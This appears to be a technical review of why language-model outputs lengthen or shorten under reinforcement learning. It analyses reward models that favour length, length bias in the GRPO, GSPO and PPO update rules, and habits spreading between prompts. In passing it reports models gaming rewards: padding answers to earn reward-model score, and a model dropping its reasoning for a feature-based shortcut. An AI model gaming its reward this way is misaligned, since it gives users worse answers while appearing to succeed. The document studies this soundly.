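If no entropy bonus favours length, the simplest explanation for outputs growing longer is that longer outputs earn more reward. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, this can happen because developers build a length bonus into the reward or because long answers are correct more often than short ones. Taken strictly, this view means that outputs grow if and only if longer ones earn more. We can test it by sampling many outputs for a prompt and comparing the scores of longer and shorter ones.

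### Reward models that favour long answers

The clearest support comes from *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of learned reward models. It trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks, using PPO (proximal policy optimization) with a KL penalty towards the starting model. Average output length rose from 100 to 230 tokens for general questions, from 203 to 257 for technical questions and from 59 to 94 for conversation.

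To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers sorted outputs into 20-token bands and compared the trained model with the starting model within each band. On general questions, better scores at a given length accounted for only 2% of the total gain. That figure is unreliable because the trained model's outputs were so much longer that few bands contained outputs from both models. With a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept outputs shorter, the share was 15%. In the standard runs, it was 27% for conversation and 53% for technical questions, where the starting model's outputs were already close to the maximum length and could not get much longer.

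Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|.

For example, if the target is 156 tokens, an answer of 117 tokens scores 0.75 whatever its content. The table gives the share of comparisons in which OpenAI model judges preferred each method's answer to the starting model's. The last column gives the result without any training, using the longest of eight samples from the starting model as the answer.

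| Task | Learned reward | Length-only reward | Longest of eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 58% (230 tokens) | 56% (118 tokens) | 48% (141 tokens) |
| Technical questions | 58% (257 tokens) | 59% (252 tokens) | 57% (249 tokens) |
| Conversation | 63% (94 tokens) | 64% (98 tokens) | 52% (117 tokens) |

The length-only reward reproduced nearly all of the improvement. The judges may prefer long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On two of the tasks the longest samples were even longer and did much worse, so training for length must have changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the length-only reward gave win rates of only 53%, 58% and 51%.

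The preference for length came from the reward models. Within a batch of outputs, the correlation between length and score was 0.72 for general questions, 0.55 for technical questions and 0.67 for conversation, although the preferred answers in the training data were only slightly more likely to be the longer ones. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data by length, the correlation fell to about −0.1 on both question-answering tasks. But the share of general questions on which the reward model picked the preferred answer also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is barely better than chance, so the original model had mostly learned to favour length. A reward that favours length this strongly is enough to explain why answers grow, without considering the number of possible outputs.

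Newer reward models have not removed the problem. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode switched off, on prompts from a public chatbot comparison site. Under standard GRPO, its average answer on a set of difficult chat prompts grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. They then multiplied each reward by

1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group).

With this change, outputs averaged 1,178 tokens, and the model's score on the same prompts rose from 77.2 to 92.8, slightly above the 90.6 it reached under standard GRPO. The extra 1,165 tokens under standard GRPO were evidently not needed for better answers.

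This is weaker evidence for the reward explanation than it looks, because the rescaled reward directly favours short answers. At α = 0.33, the value Li and colleagues chose, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. The longer answer therefore has to score about 25% higher to end up with the same rescaled reward. A penalty of this size might stop answers from getting longer whatever the cause, including a drift due to counting.

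On a second set of chat prompts, GRPO lengthened the smaller Qwen3-4B's answers from 737 to 1,993 tokens, while their score from an outside judge fell from 40.1 to 33.9. Training optimised the reward model's score instead, which could still have been higher for the longer answers.

### Checked answers on hard and easy problems

When a checker marks answers as right or wrong, longer outputs receive more reward only if they are correct more often. Li and colleagues also used standard GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, a model that already reasons at length, in separate runs on mathematics and programming. AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, and the last two tests are programming benchmarks.

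| Test | Accuracy before and after | Average tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.4% → 57.1% | 13,213 → 11,079 |
| AIME 2025 | 39.4% → 44.7% | 14,032 → 12,540 |
| AMC 2023 | 89.8% → 90.3% | 6,385 → 7,256 |
| MATH-500 | 92.1% → 92.1% | 3,994 → 5,006 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.7% → 42.4% | 11,496 → 10,956 |
| MultiPL-E | 69.7% → 71.1% | 4,121 → 4,794 |

Outputs became shorter on the three hardest tests, where accuracy rose by about five points, and longer on the three easiest, where accuracy hardly changed. A universal drift towards length should have lengthened outputs on all six. The strict reward explanation does not easily fit the results either, because outputs on MATH-500 grew by a quarter with no gain in accuracy. If longer outputs were rewarded more, it must have been on other problems.

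Accuracy can also peak at a moderate length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compares policies trained from three small models with different methods and strengths of length control. In many cases accuracy rose with average length, then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best policy trained from Qwen3-4B-Base with a length penalty reached 24.7% at about 6,600 tokens, while the one trained without a penalty reached 19.5% at more than 12,000. The pattern was milder for Qwen3-1.7B, whose policy without a penalty did as well as the best penalised one or slightly better.

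The accuracy of each policy's most common answer, however, kept rising with length. Suppose two policies each answer two problems ten times. The first writes briefly and gets nine answers right on one problem and four on the other, where its six wrong answers are all the same. Its accuracy is 65%, but its most common answer is right on only one problem. The second writes at length and gets six answers right on each problem. Its accuracy is 60%, but its most common answer is right on both. Similarly, in the measurements, the longer-writing policies' most common answer was right on more problems, but more of their individual samples were wrong.

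Standard reward training scores each output separately, so it doesn't reward a better majority answer. If length grew only when longer outputs earned more, we might expect growth to stop near the length where single-sample accuracy peaks. The unpenalised Qwen3-4B-Base policy's outputs grew well past that length. However, this comparison is between policies that had each learned to write at a different length. A policy that averages 12,000 tokens may do worse overall than one that averages 6,600, even if its own longer outputs score higher than its shorter ones.

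### Why comparisons across prompts mislead

Several studies pool outputs from many problems and find that longer outputs are wrong more often. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports this for six mathematics datasets. Outputs close to the 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong, but the trend also held among outputs that finished well before the limit. The trend was stronger in models trained with rewards than in models trained to imitate worked solutions. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) also found that accuracy on science questions fell as outputs got longer, as did the models' stated confidence.

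These results don't tell us which way training will push length, because hard problems draw longer outputs and more mistakes. Here is an invented example with two prompts, each of which gets equal numbers of shorter and longer outputs:

| Prompt | Shorter outputs | Longer outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 tokens, 90% correct | 1,000 tokens, 95% correct |
| Hard | 4,000 tokens, 10% correct | 8,000 tokens, 20% correct |

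On each of the two prompts, longer outputs are correct more often. The pattern reverses when we pool the prompts, with outputs of up to 1,000 tokens correct 92.5% of the time and outputs of 4,000 or more correct only 15% of the time. GRPO compares an output only with others for the same prompt, so it would reinforce the longer outputs on both.

Many prompts also contribute nothing to this comparison. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight outputs for each problem in two popular training sets. Only 46.9% of the problems in one set and 27.1% in the other produced both right and wrong answers. On the rest, every output earned the same reward, so reward could not vary with length. Measurements of how length affects reward should therefore concentrate on problems that the model solves only some of the time.

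### Short and long answers to the same question

Shorter outputs to the same question are also usually more accurate, at least in models that already reason at length. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compares the shortest, the longest and a randomly chosen output for each question. The longest outputs were between 5.4 and 18.8 percentage points less accurate than the random ones, and the shortest were up to 34.5 points more accurate than the longest. The comparison excluded outputs that hit the maximum length before the reasoning ended, so truncation doesn't explain the gap.

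*SEER* (2025) gives a smaller example from a single programming problem. The median failed output from a 7-billion-parameter model had 9,489 tokens, compared with 8,296 for the median successful output, and failed outputs from two larger models also tended to be longer. One problem can't establish a general rule, and some of the failures may have been long outputs that reached the length limit before finishing.

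*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) ranks the samples for each question by length and finds more mixed results. On a set of school mathematics problems, the model answered a noticeable share of questions correctly only in samples slightly longer than the shortest. The longest sample was wrong on about 10% of the questions that the second-longest had answered correctly. This doesn't by itself show that the extra length hurt, because the longest sample would also fail on 10% of those questions if length made no difference and each sample had a 90% chance of being right. We would also need to know how often the longest sample was right and the second-longest wrong.

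Long outputs could be wrong because extra reasoning introduces mistakes, or long because the model is stuck and keeps trying. Under the covariance rule, training should lower average length in either case.

A few very long failures can raise the average a lot, though. Suppose a model writes ten outputs for a prompt. Five have 1,000 tokens, and three of these are correct. Four have 2,000 tokens, and all of these are correct. The last loops for 10,000 tokens and is wrong. The average length is 2,300 tokens. If training makes the model write only the correct outputs, in their original proportions, the average falls to 1,571. Without the looping output, the average would have risen from 1,444 to 1,571. Average length can therefore fall while ordinary outputs get longer. This may have happened on the AIME problems in Li and colleagues' table, where very long failures are probably most common,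 but we can't confirm this from their averages.

Most of these measurements come from models that have already learned to reason at length. They fit cases in which further training shortens outputs, but they can't explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's outputs grew longer when it was trained from a base model. When a model rarely works through a problem, its longer outputs may be the only ones that contain any working, so they could be correct more often than its shorter ones.

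### Training that shortens outputs

Outputs that shrink even though the reward doesn't limit length are a harder test for the counting argument. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, used a puzzle in which the model is given a list of numbers and must pick out as many as possible that increase while keeping their original order. The answer for 797, 476, 335, 452 and 606 is 3, because the best choice is 335, 452 and 606. The reward was 1 if the model gave the right count and 0 otherwise.

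Any amount of text could come before the answer, so a huge number of long outputs would have earned the full reward. No KL penalty kept the model near its original length. But after a few GRPO updates, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stopped showing its reasoning and gave only terse answers.

The language model seems to have learned a shortcut. Alam and Rastogi fitted a statistical model that predicted its answers from simple features of the list, such as how often one number was larger than the one before. After training, these features explained about 74% of the variation in the answers, compared with none before. Estimating a small whole number like this takes very few tokens. If written reasoning didn't make the count more accurate, the reward didn't favour keeping it.

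In another run, 10% of the reward depended on the format, which included tags around the reasoning. Outputs stayed close to their original length, and final accuracy was similar. This run had a maximum length of 7,680 tokens instead of 2,048, so the format bonus may not account for all of the difference. By the end, nearly every output included Python code, up from 35% before training, but the model didn't work through the code to get its answer. So training can make useless text more common without making outputs longer.

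Audio models may show a similar collapse, though the evidence is thinner. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. They say their method avoids both a "degenerate collapse" of the reasoning and unbounded growth. In an example from the model trained with standard GRPO, the reasoning is a single line based on one prominent word in the recording, and it leads to the wrong answer. As in the sequence puzzle, a guess can earn the full reward without any reasoning.

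Their own method also scores the reasoning against a list of criteria, which encourages the model to write more so that it meets more of them. To offset this, they added a length penalty. With their settings, each extra 100 tokens lowers the reward by about 0.06, and meeting one more criterion of average weight raises it by about 0.1. Meeting another criterion therefore increases the total reward if it takes fewer than about 170 extra tokens. Length settled at a stable level with this penalty, but when the penalty was too weak, the model wrote overlong reasoning to satisfy more criteria. Length thus depended on how much the reward fell with each extra token, as the reward explanation predicts.

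*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* has the most direct comparison, between two runs that differed only in their training data. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with GSPO on ViRL39K, a collection of questions on mathematics, science, charts and social science, made its outputs much shorter. Its outputs grew longer instead when the developers added DAPO-MATH-17K, a set of mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They think the added problems need more complex reasoning, so longer answers scored higher. They don't report accuracy by length on the two datasets, which would have tested this directly.

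Another possible explanation is GSPO's update rule, which, according to the same paper, favours short outputs when most answers are correct and long ones when most are wrong. Harder problems could therefore lengthen outputs by lowering the success rate, even if long answers were no more accurate than short ones. Either way, the model had the same vocabulary and maximum length in both runs, so the number of possible long outputs can't explain why length moved in opposite directions.

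### How a defender of the counting argument can reply

These cases rule out a drift that always makes outputs longer, but the larger number of high-scoring long outputs could still increase length once the easy improvements have run out. Evolved programs also stay about the same size for several generations before they bloat. On this view, the sequence model's outputs got shorter while it was still learning a better way to earn reward. The point about timing is fair, but the model lost its reasoning after the first few of its 120 updates, and Alam and Rastogi still describe the final models from the two rewards as answering in different styles.

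The defender could add that the collapsed model could not return to long outputs, because training only reinforces outputs that the model samples. In the sequence experiment, each update used 256 prompts with eight outputs each, or 2,048 in total. If the chance of a long output had dropped to one in 10,000, the model would have written one about every five updates, too few for much drift within the run. However, with this reply the defender gives up the central claim of the counting argument, because the result then depends on the probability of long outputs rather than their number.

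A more cautious reply is that other effects hid the drift towards longer outputs. A maximum length, an update rule that favours brevity or a successful shortcut could each outweigh a small upward pressure. Runs in which outputs shrink can't refute this reply, since length reflects the sum of all these effects. Runs in which outputs grow can support it only if they rule out the same alternatives. A useful test would use prompts on which long and short outputs are equally likely to be correct, and an update rule that favours neither. If outputs still grew, the reward explanation would be incomplete, and the growth would be evidence specifically for the counting argument.

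## Length changes produced by the update rule

The most common update rules have a length bias. GRPO, GSPO and most public versions of PPO all divide by output length at some point. Several researchers think this division causes much of the growth in output length, regardless of how many high-scoring outputs are long.

### The division by length in GRPO

For each prompt, GRPO samples G outputs and maximises

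(1/G) Σ_i (1/L_i) Σ_t min[ρ_it A_i, clip(ρ_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i].

Here L_i is the length of output i, and A_i is its advantage, which GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The ratio ρ_it compares the current probability of token t with its probability when the output was sampled. The clip function limits this ratio, so a token stops contributing once its probability has moved far enough in the favoured direction. At the start of an update every ratio is 1, and each token in output i has weight A_i/L_i, apart from the common factor 1/G.

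Suppose two wrong answers have 100 and 1,000 tokens, and both have an advantage of −1. Dividing by length gives each token a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one, so training discourages each token of the long answer a tenth as strongly. For two correct answers of the same lengths with an advantage of +1, the weights are 0.01 and 0.001, so training encourages each token of the short answer more. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this bias may explain part of the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's outputs, which many people had taken as a sign of better reasoning.

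Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) object in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* that a longer output has more tokens to sum, which offsets the larger divisor. They are right that the total weight is −1 for both wrong answers. But the gradient of the expected reward gives every token the full weight A_i, so the totals would be −100 and −1,000. GRPO therefore underweights long outputs relative to that gradient.

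*VL Norm* (2025) shows that the random noise in an output's gradient, measured as variance, grows roughly in proportion to the output's length. Removing the division by length therefore reduces bias but makes updates noisier, a trade-off that *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) also notes.

### When the division makes outputs longer

The division favours short outputs among the correct ones and long outputs among the wrong ones. To find the net effect, we can return to the idealised update behind the covariance rule and replace each output's advantage A with A/L. The average length L̄ then changes at the rate

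Cov(L, A/L) = average of A − L̄ × average of (A/L).

The advantages average zero, so only the second term remains. For a 0/1 reward with success probability p, and leaving out the division by the standard deviation, which doesn't affect the sign, the rate is

L̄ × p(1 − p) × (average of 1/L over wrong outputs − average of 1/L over correct outputs).

If correct and wrong outputs have the same distribution of lengths, the net change in average length is zero. In the earlier example with outputs of 100, 200 and 400 tokens and a success rate of 0.3 at every length, the correct outputs lower the average length at a rate of 0.07 and the wrong ones raise it at the same rate.

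This balance holds even when few outputs are correct, because GRPO gives rare successes larger advantages. If two of eight outputs are correct, each has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the six wrong ones has an advantage of −0.58, so the totals are about 3.5 and −3.5.

Dividing by length can still make outputs longer when they would otherwise get shorter, if some wrong outputs are very long. Suppose half of a model's outputs are correct and have 1,000 tokens each. The wrong half is split evenly between outputs of 500 and 3,000 tokens. Wrong outputs average 1,750 tokens, so an update without the division would make outputs shorter. But the average of 1/L is about 0.00117 for the wrong outputs and 0.001 for the correct ones, so GRPO makes outputs longer. It mostly suppresses the 500-token wrong outputs, because each token in the 3,000-token ones has so little weight.

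Han and colleagues' tally of decisions to continue or stop gives essentially the same condition if we divide each output's contribution by its length. Their condition compares plain average lengths because their training weights all the tokens in a group equally.

This effect should be stronger in models whose outputs vary more in length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* measured how much outputs for the same prompt varied in length early in training. The standard deviation was 110% of the average length for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 45% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which already reasoned at length. GRPO was unstable on the first model and stable on the second.

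The same paper reports an experiment that sampled 16 outputs per prompt and trained on only the eight shortest. This should have favoured shorter outputs, but for both models, outputs grew longer than in a run without the filter. The paper suggests that the filter also removed the long outputs that failed, so training never discouraged them.

### Results without the division

Liu and colleagues removed GRPO's divisions by length and by the standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, using competition mathematics problems and a 0/1 reward.

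Outputs grew longer under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, outputs kept growing under GRPO, but their growth slowed under Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers on five mathematics benchmarks were much shorter with Dr. GRPO. There was a similar contrast in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that had received extra training on mathematical text. GRPO's biased formula therefore seems to cause much of the late growth in these runs, but not the early growth that comes with a rising reward.

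Dr. GRPO makes two changes at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from length. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tested the division by the standard deviation separately, on the Countdown number puzzle. A correctly formatted answer earned 0.1, and a correct solution earned up to 0.9 more. Early in training, a weak model earns only 0 or 0.1. In a group split evenly between those two rewards, each reward differs from the average by 0.05, and dividing by the standard deviation turns this into an advantage of +1 or −1, 20 times as large.

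With this division, outputs grew faster and stayed longer. The researchers then did two more runs, one keeping only the positive advantages and the other only the negative ones. Output lengths in the positive-only run were similar to those in the run without the division, while the negative-only run reproduced the extra growth. The researchers attribute this to negative updates lowering the probability of every sampled token, including the end token after the answer, so the model tends to keep writing. This could also explain the garbled text after the answers in *Ring-Zero* without relying on the number of possible endings.

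Growth in output length under PPO is not independent evidence either. PPO's published formula doesn't divide by output length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source versions they examined do. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every text fills a context of the same length.

*R²PO* (2026) reports the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately for 100 school mathematics problems. Between an early stage of GRPO training and a later one, wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones stayed at 212. The growth in wrong answers fits the bias, but the bias should also have shortened the correct answers. As a model improves, the problems it still gets wrong are harder on average, which could by itself lengthen the wrong answers.

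### PPO and unsolved problems

PPO doesn't compare outputs within a group. It trains a second network, the value network, to predict the final reward from each point in an output. If V_t is the prediction before token t and r_t is the reward for that token, the advantage of token t is

δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …, where δ_t = r_t + V_(t+1) − V_t.

Only the last token earns a reward. Fatemi and colleagues show that, if the predictions change little from token to token, the average loss over an output of length T is roughly proportional to

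−R / (T(1 − λ)),

where R is the final reward minus the last prediction and λ is below 1. With the common setting λ = 0.95 and R = −0.5, this is 0.01 for an output of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. Failures therefore produce less loss when they are longer. For successes the loss is negative, and shorter outputs have the lower loss.

To test this, Fatemi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every output received a reward of −0.5. Outputs grew longer and the loss fell. They call this direct evidence that minimising the loss makes outputs longer. But the formula predicts a lower loss for longer failures whatever made them longer, so the correlation doesn't identify the cause.

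A better argument rests on the factor λ. If the model stops now and fails, the end token receives the full penalty of −0.5. If it writes 100 more tokens and then fails, the decision to continue receives only 0.95^100 of that penalty, about −0.003. Training therefore favours delaying failure, even without the division by length. The effect should fade as the value network learns to predict −0.5, because R then approaches zero.

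For GRPO, Fatemi and colleagues prove that lowering the end token's probability reduces the loss when the advantage is negative. This does not show that outputs get longer, because lowering the probability of any other token in the same output also reduces the loss. When stopping and continuing at a given point lead to the same advantage, the updates for the two choices cancel on average, as in the earlier calculation about padding.

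On the four unsolved problems, PPO lengthened outputs, but GRPO shortened them to fewer than 80 tokens even though every advantage was zero. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that short outputs incur a smaller KL penalty. But a policy identical to the starting model has no KL penalty at any output length, so something else must have first moved the policy away from the starting model.

They also proposed a second phase of training on problems that the model solves at least occasionally. Training with PPO on only eight mathematics problems shortened outputs considerably. The table gives results before and after this phase for two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models.

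| Test | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9% → 90.3% | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3% → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4% → 88.1% | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7% → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |

Accuracy fell by one to three points on every mathematics test and rose only on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. These results are favourable because the researchers chose versions of the models that gave short outputs with reasonable accuracy.

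The shortening fits their account of PPO and the reward explanation equally well. Before this phase, the smaller model's correct answers on MATH-500 averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519. If its correct answers were also shorter on the eight training problems, an update with no length bias would have shortened its outputs too.

### Why GSPO shortens outputs

GSPO replaces the separate token ratios with a single ratio for the whole output,

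s_i = [π(y_i) / π_old(y_i)]^(1/L_i),

and maximises the average of min[s_i A_i, clip(s_i) A_i] over the group. The formula has no visible division by length, but the exponent 1/L_i brings it back. When we differentiate s_i, each token again gets a weight of A_i/L_i, multiplied by s_i, which is close to 1.

GSPO also clips whole outputs. In the experiments in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, a wrong output stopped contributing to the update once its ratio fell below 0.998, while a correct one contributed until its ratio exceeded 1.0025. Clipping therefore removed more wrong outputs than correct ones, and the correct ones dominated the update.

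This upsets the balance that keeps GRPO's bias small. If only correct outputs contribute and length is unrelated to correctness, the idealised rate becomes

p(1 − p) × (1 − L̄ × average of 1/L).

This is negative whenever lengths vary, because the average of 1/L is then greater than 1/L̄. If only wrong outputs contribute, the sign reverses and outputs grow. Dividing by length can therefore make outputs shorter or longer, depending on which outputs the update leaves out.

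The paper compared GRPO and GSPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, changing only the loss. Outputs grew longer under GRPO and collapsed in length under GSPO. The corrected method multiplies each output's term in the loss by the output's length, L_i, to cancel the division by length, and it produced much longer outputs than GSPO on two text models.

| Model | Tokens with GSPO | Tokens with correction | AIME 2024 accuracy |
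|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% → 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% → 83.6% |

Correcting the length bias made outputs 51% and 63% longer here, whereas in Liu and colleagues' experiments it limited their growth. The correction doesn't change how many good outputs exist at each length, so differences this large must come from the update rule and the effect the reward can have under it.

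### A biased update as a biased mutation

We can use Price's equation to separate the two influences. The transmission term for language models is zero, but we can split the selection term by comparing the update with one that gives every token the full advantage. For a small update of size η and any constant c that sets the overall scale, the change in average length under GRPO is

η Cov(L, A) + η Cov(L, A × (c/L − 1)).

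The first part of the change in length is the growth or shrinkage due to the reward. The second comes from the update formula alone and is analogous to a length-biased mutation operator in genetic programming.

GRPO's length bias does not depend on the number of possible outputs, unlike that of Langdon's "unbiased" mutation. If we cut the vocabulary from 100,000 tokens to ten but kept the probabilities, lengths and rewards of the sampled outputs the same, the formula would give exactly the same bias. Length growth from this bias therefore does not support the counting argument.

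Length-neutral mutation stopped bloat in Langdon's searches that kept a single program at a time. Reward training also keeps a single policy, so the equivalent test is to make the update length-neutral and see whether outputs stop growing.

### Growth under corrected rules

Outputs often keep growing. Besides Dr. GRPO, the main alternative is to divide the whole group's loss by its total number of tokens, as DAPO and the version of GRPO in *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) do. All tokens in a group then share the same divisor, so a long failure gets as much weight per token as a short one. Groups with longer outputs still get less weight per token than other groups, and *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes both this correction and Dr. GRPO's as partial.

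The Qwen3-4B-Base policy in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* trained with this shared divisor, and its outputs still grew well past the length at which they were most accurate. The usual division by each output's length therefore cannot explain the growth. Training had no KL penalty, and each batch of outputs was used for only one update, so the policy never learned from outdated samples.

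In preliminary runs on Qwen3-1.7B-Base in the same paper, other settings affected whether outputs grew or shrank. When the developers sampled outputs for 512 prompts and made 16 updates from them, outputs became shorter and accuracy fell. When they sampled outputs for 64 prompts for each update, outputs grew steadily longer. They link the shrinkage to a growing mismatch between the probabilities computed during sampling and during training.

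The biased formula doesn't always produce longer outputs either. Under standard GRPO, the outputs of Yu and colleagues' audio model shrank to nearly zero length. *CodeReasoner* (2025) also reports shorter outputs after GRPO training on questions about what a program does, and attributes this to the maximum length, which cut off many outputs at first but only 5% by the end.

No published comparison measures what fraction of the growth comes from dividing by length. Under Dr. GRPO, length rose with reward early in training, which the reward explanation can account for if longer outputs were correct more often. The growth of Qwen3-4B-Base past its most accurate length is harder to explain this way and leaves more room for the counting argument. Wu and colleagues also found growth that no correction to these formulas would remove. It occurred on prompts that the model already solved every time,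 where every advantage is zero and dividing by length changes nothing.

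## Growth on prompts where every output earns the same reward

Prompts that a model always solves are the closest equivalent in reward training to a population of equally fit programs. Every advantage on these prompts is zero, so if outputs still grow longer on them, neither the reward nor GRPO's division by length can directly explain the growth.

### Longer answers to problems the model already solves

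Wu and colleagues selected problems for which every sampled output was correct at the start of training, then tracked the average output length on those problems while they trained a model with GRPO. Outputs became longer, as they did when the same base model was trained only on example answers, with no reward. Both results held on training problems and on separate test problems.

The test problems matter because they never affect the update. A training problem can enter the set by luck and still affect the update if a later group contains a failure. With groups of 32 outputs, the size in Wu and colleagues' main experiments, a problem that the model solves 99% of the time produces an all-correct group 72% of the time.

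Outputs on such problems can be much longer than they need to be. In one example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B took 22,514 tokens to find the product of two numbers defined by logarithms. A version that Wu and colleagues had trained to be concise gave the same correct answer in 959 tokens.

The growth on these prompts looks like the drift along a plateau of equal reward that the counting argument predicts, but it has to come from updates on other prompts. These prompts produce no update, so training on them can't move the policy along the plateau the way crossover and mutation move evolved programs.

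Han and colleagues conclude from their tally of stopping decisions that, under GRPO, a model gains from longer outputs only if they are correct more often. That may be true of the prompts that produce the update, but outputs can still grow longer on other prompts where every output earns the same reward.

### How habits spread between prompts

Wu and colleagues suggest that the model learns habits on hard problems and then applies them to easy ones. They counted words that often introduce a check or a new line of reasoning, such as "however" and "wait". During GRPO training, these words became more frequent both on test problems that the model always solved and on those it solved less than 60% of the time. Outputs also grew longer, especially on the hard problems. Reconsidering an answer to a hard problem can correct it, but the same weights produce the answers to easy problems, so the model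 starts reconsidering those too.

The word counts are weak evidence for this, because a longer text contains more of most words whatever made it longer. The list also includes very common words such as "then", "so" and "some". Their frequency per thousand tokens would be more informative.

Their training method provides better evidence. When all the outputs in a group are correct, it cuts off any output that is more than three standard deviations longer than the group's average. An output that loses its final answer this way counts as wrong. If this happens to one output in a group of 32, its advantage is about −5.6 and each of the others gets about +0.18, so training on the group now favours shorter outputs.

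The method cut fewer than 0.5% of outputs, yet outputs became shorter overall. On AIME 2024, they averaged 5,151 tokens, against 6,879 in a run without the cuts, and accuracy was about the same (52.2% and 51.5%). The rule never cuts an output in a group that contains a failure, so a push towards brevity on easy problems must have spread to hard ones. The 0.5% figure understates that push, because all-correct groups with no cut outputs contribute nothing to the update.

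The growth from training on examples is hard to explain with the counting argument, because this training involves no search for reward and therefore no plateau. The model probably copied long reasoning from the examples and used it on easy problems too. A habit of long reasoning that spreads to easy problems can explain the growth in both models, although this doesn't rule out some additional drift under GRPO.

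If length habits learned on some problems carry over to others, outputs on easy problems should sometimes get shorter. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of methods, training a 7-billion-parameter model with DAPO shortened its outputs on AIME 2024 from 13,088 to 9,983 tokens and on the much easier MATH-500 from 4,026 to 3,658. Li and colleagues' results for the same starting model are harder to explain, because standard GRPO shortened its outputs on AIME but lengthened them on MATH-500. Habits could still have carried over if the model's ordinary AIME outputs also grew, but the loss of a few very long failures hid that growth.

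### Random and constant rewards

When every output for a prompt earns the same reward, the rewards give GRPO no training signal, so it learns nothing from that prompt unless the objective has another term. Fatemi and colleagues' experiment with four unsolved problems was close to this case. Outputs grew longer under PPO and shorter under GRPO. The same long outputs were possible under both methods, so the number of possible long outputs can't explain the difference.

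Random rewards keep the policy moving without telling it anything about the outputs. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, analysed GRPO when a fair coin decides whether each output earns 0 or 1. Swapping the zeros and ones in a group reverses every advantage, so the average update is zero. The updates still vary around zero, with covariance

C = (a_G / G) × F, where a_G = 1 − 2^(1−G).

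G is the group size. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each change in the weights affects the probabilities of the model's own outputs.

An average update of zero can still change behaviour on average. For any quantity that varies smoothly with the weights, such as average output length, the expected change after a small step of size η is about

(η²/2) × trace(H C),

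where H contains the second derivatives of that quantity with respect to the weights. Mao and colleagues point out that this change can be positive or negative.

Random changes to the end token's score can make outputs longer or shorter on average. Suppose a model stops with a probability of 1/500 after every token, so its outputs average 500 tokens, and noise raises or lowers the end token's score by 0.5 with equal probability. If the noise is the same at every position, the average length becomes either 304 or 824 tokens, and the mean of the two is 564. If each position has its own independent noise, the average length falls to about 444, because raising the score increases the stopping probability by more than lowering it decreases it. Neither calculation uses the number of possible texts.

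If the reward explanation is right, random rewards should cause no consistent change in length, because the expected covariance between length and reward is zero. The bias from dividing by length should cause none either, because the average advantage is zero at every length. If the number of long outputs causes a drift, however, outputs should get longer in most runs.

Existing experiments with random rewards can't test this prediction well, because they were mainly about accuracy. Mao and colleagues limited answers to arithmetic problems to 96 tokens, which left little room for growth. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on coin-flip rewards and tracked its accuracy and entropy. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, although clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. A small detail of the update rule can therefore affect how a policy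 changes even when the reward contains no information.

In Chen and colleagues' theory, unclipped random rewards also affect the entropy of a choice between two options. On average, they lower it if the likelier option has a probability below about 0.82, and raise it otherwise. If this applies to the choice between stopping and continuing, a model that stops with probability 0.95 after a finished answer should add extra text more often. In the middle of a sentence, where stopping is very unlikely, the same effect should make the model stop slightly more often. The net effect on length depends on how much the stopping probability changes at each kind of position.

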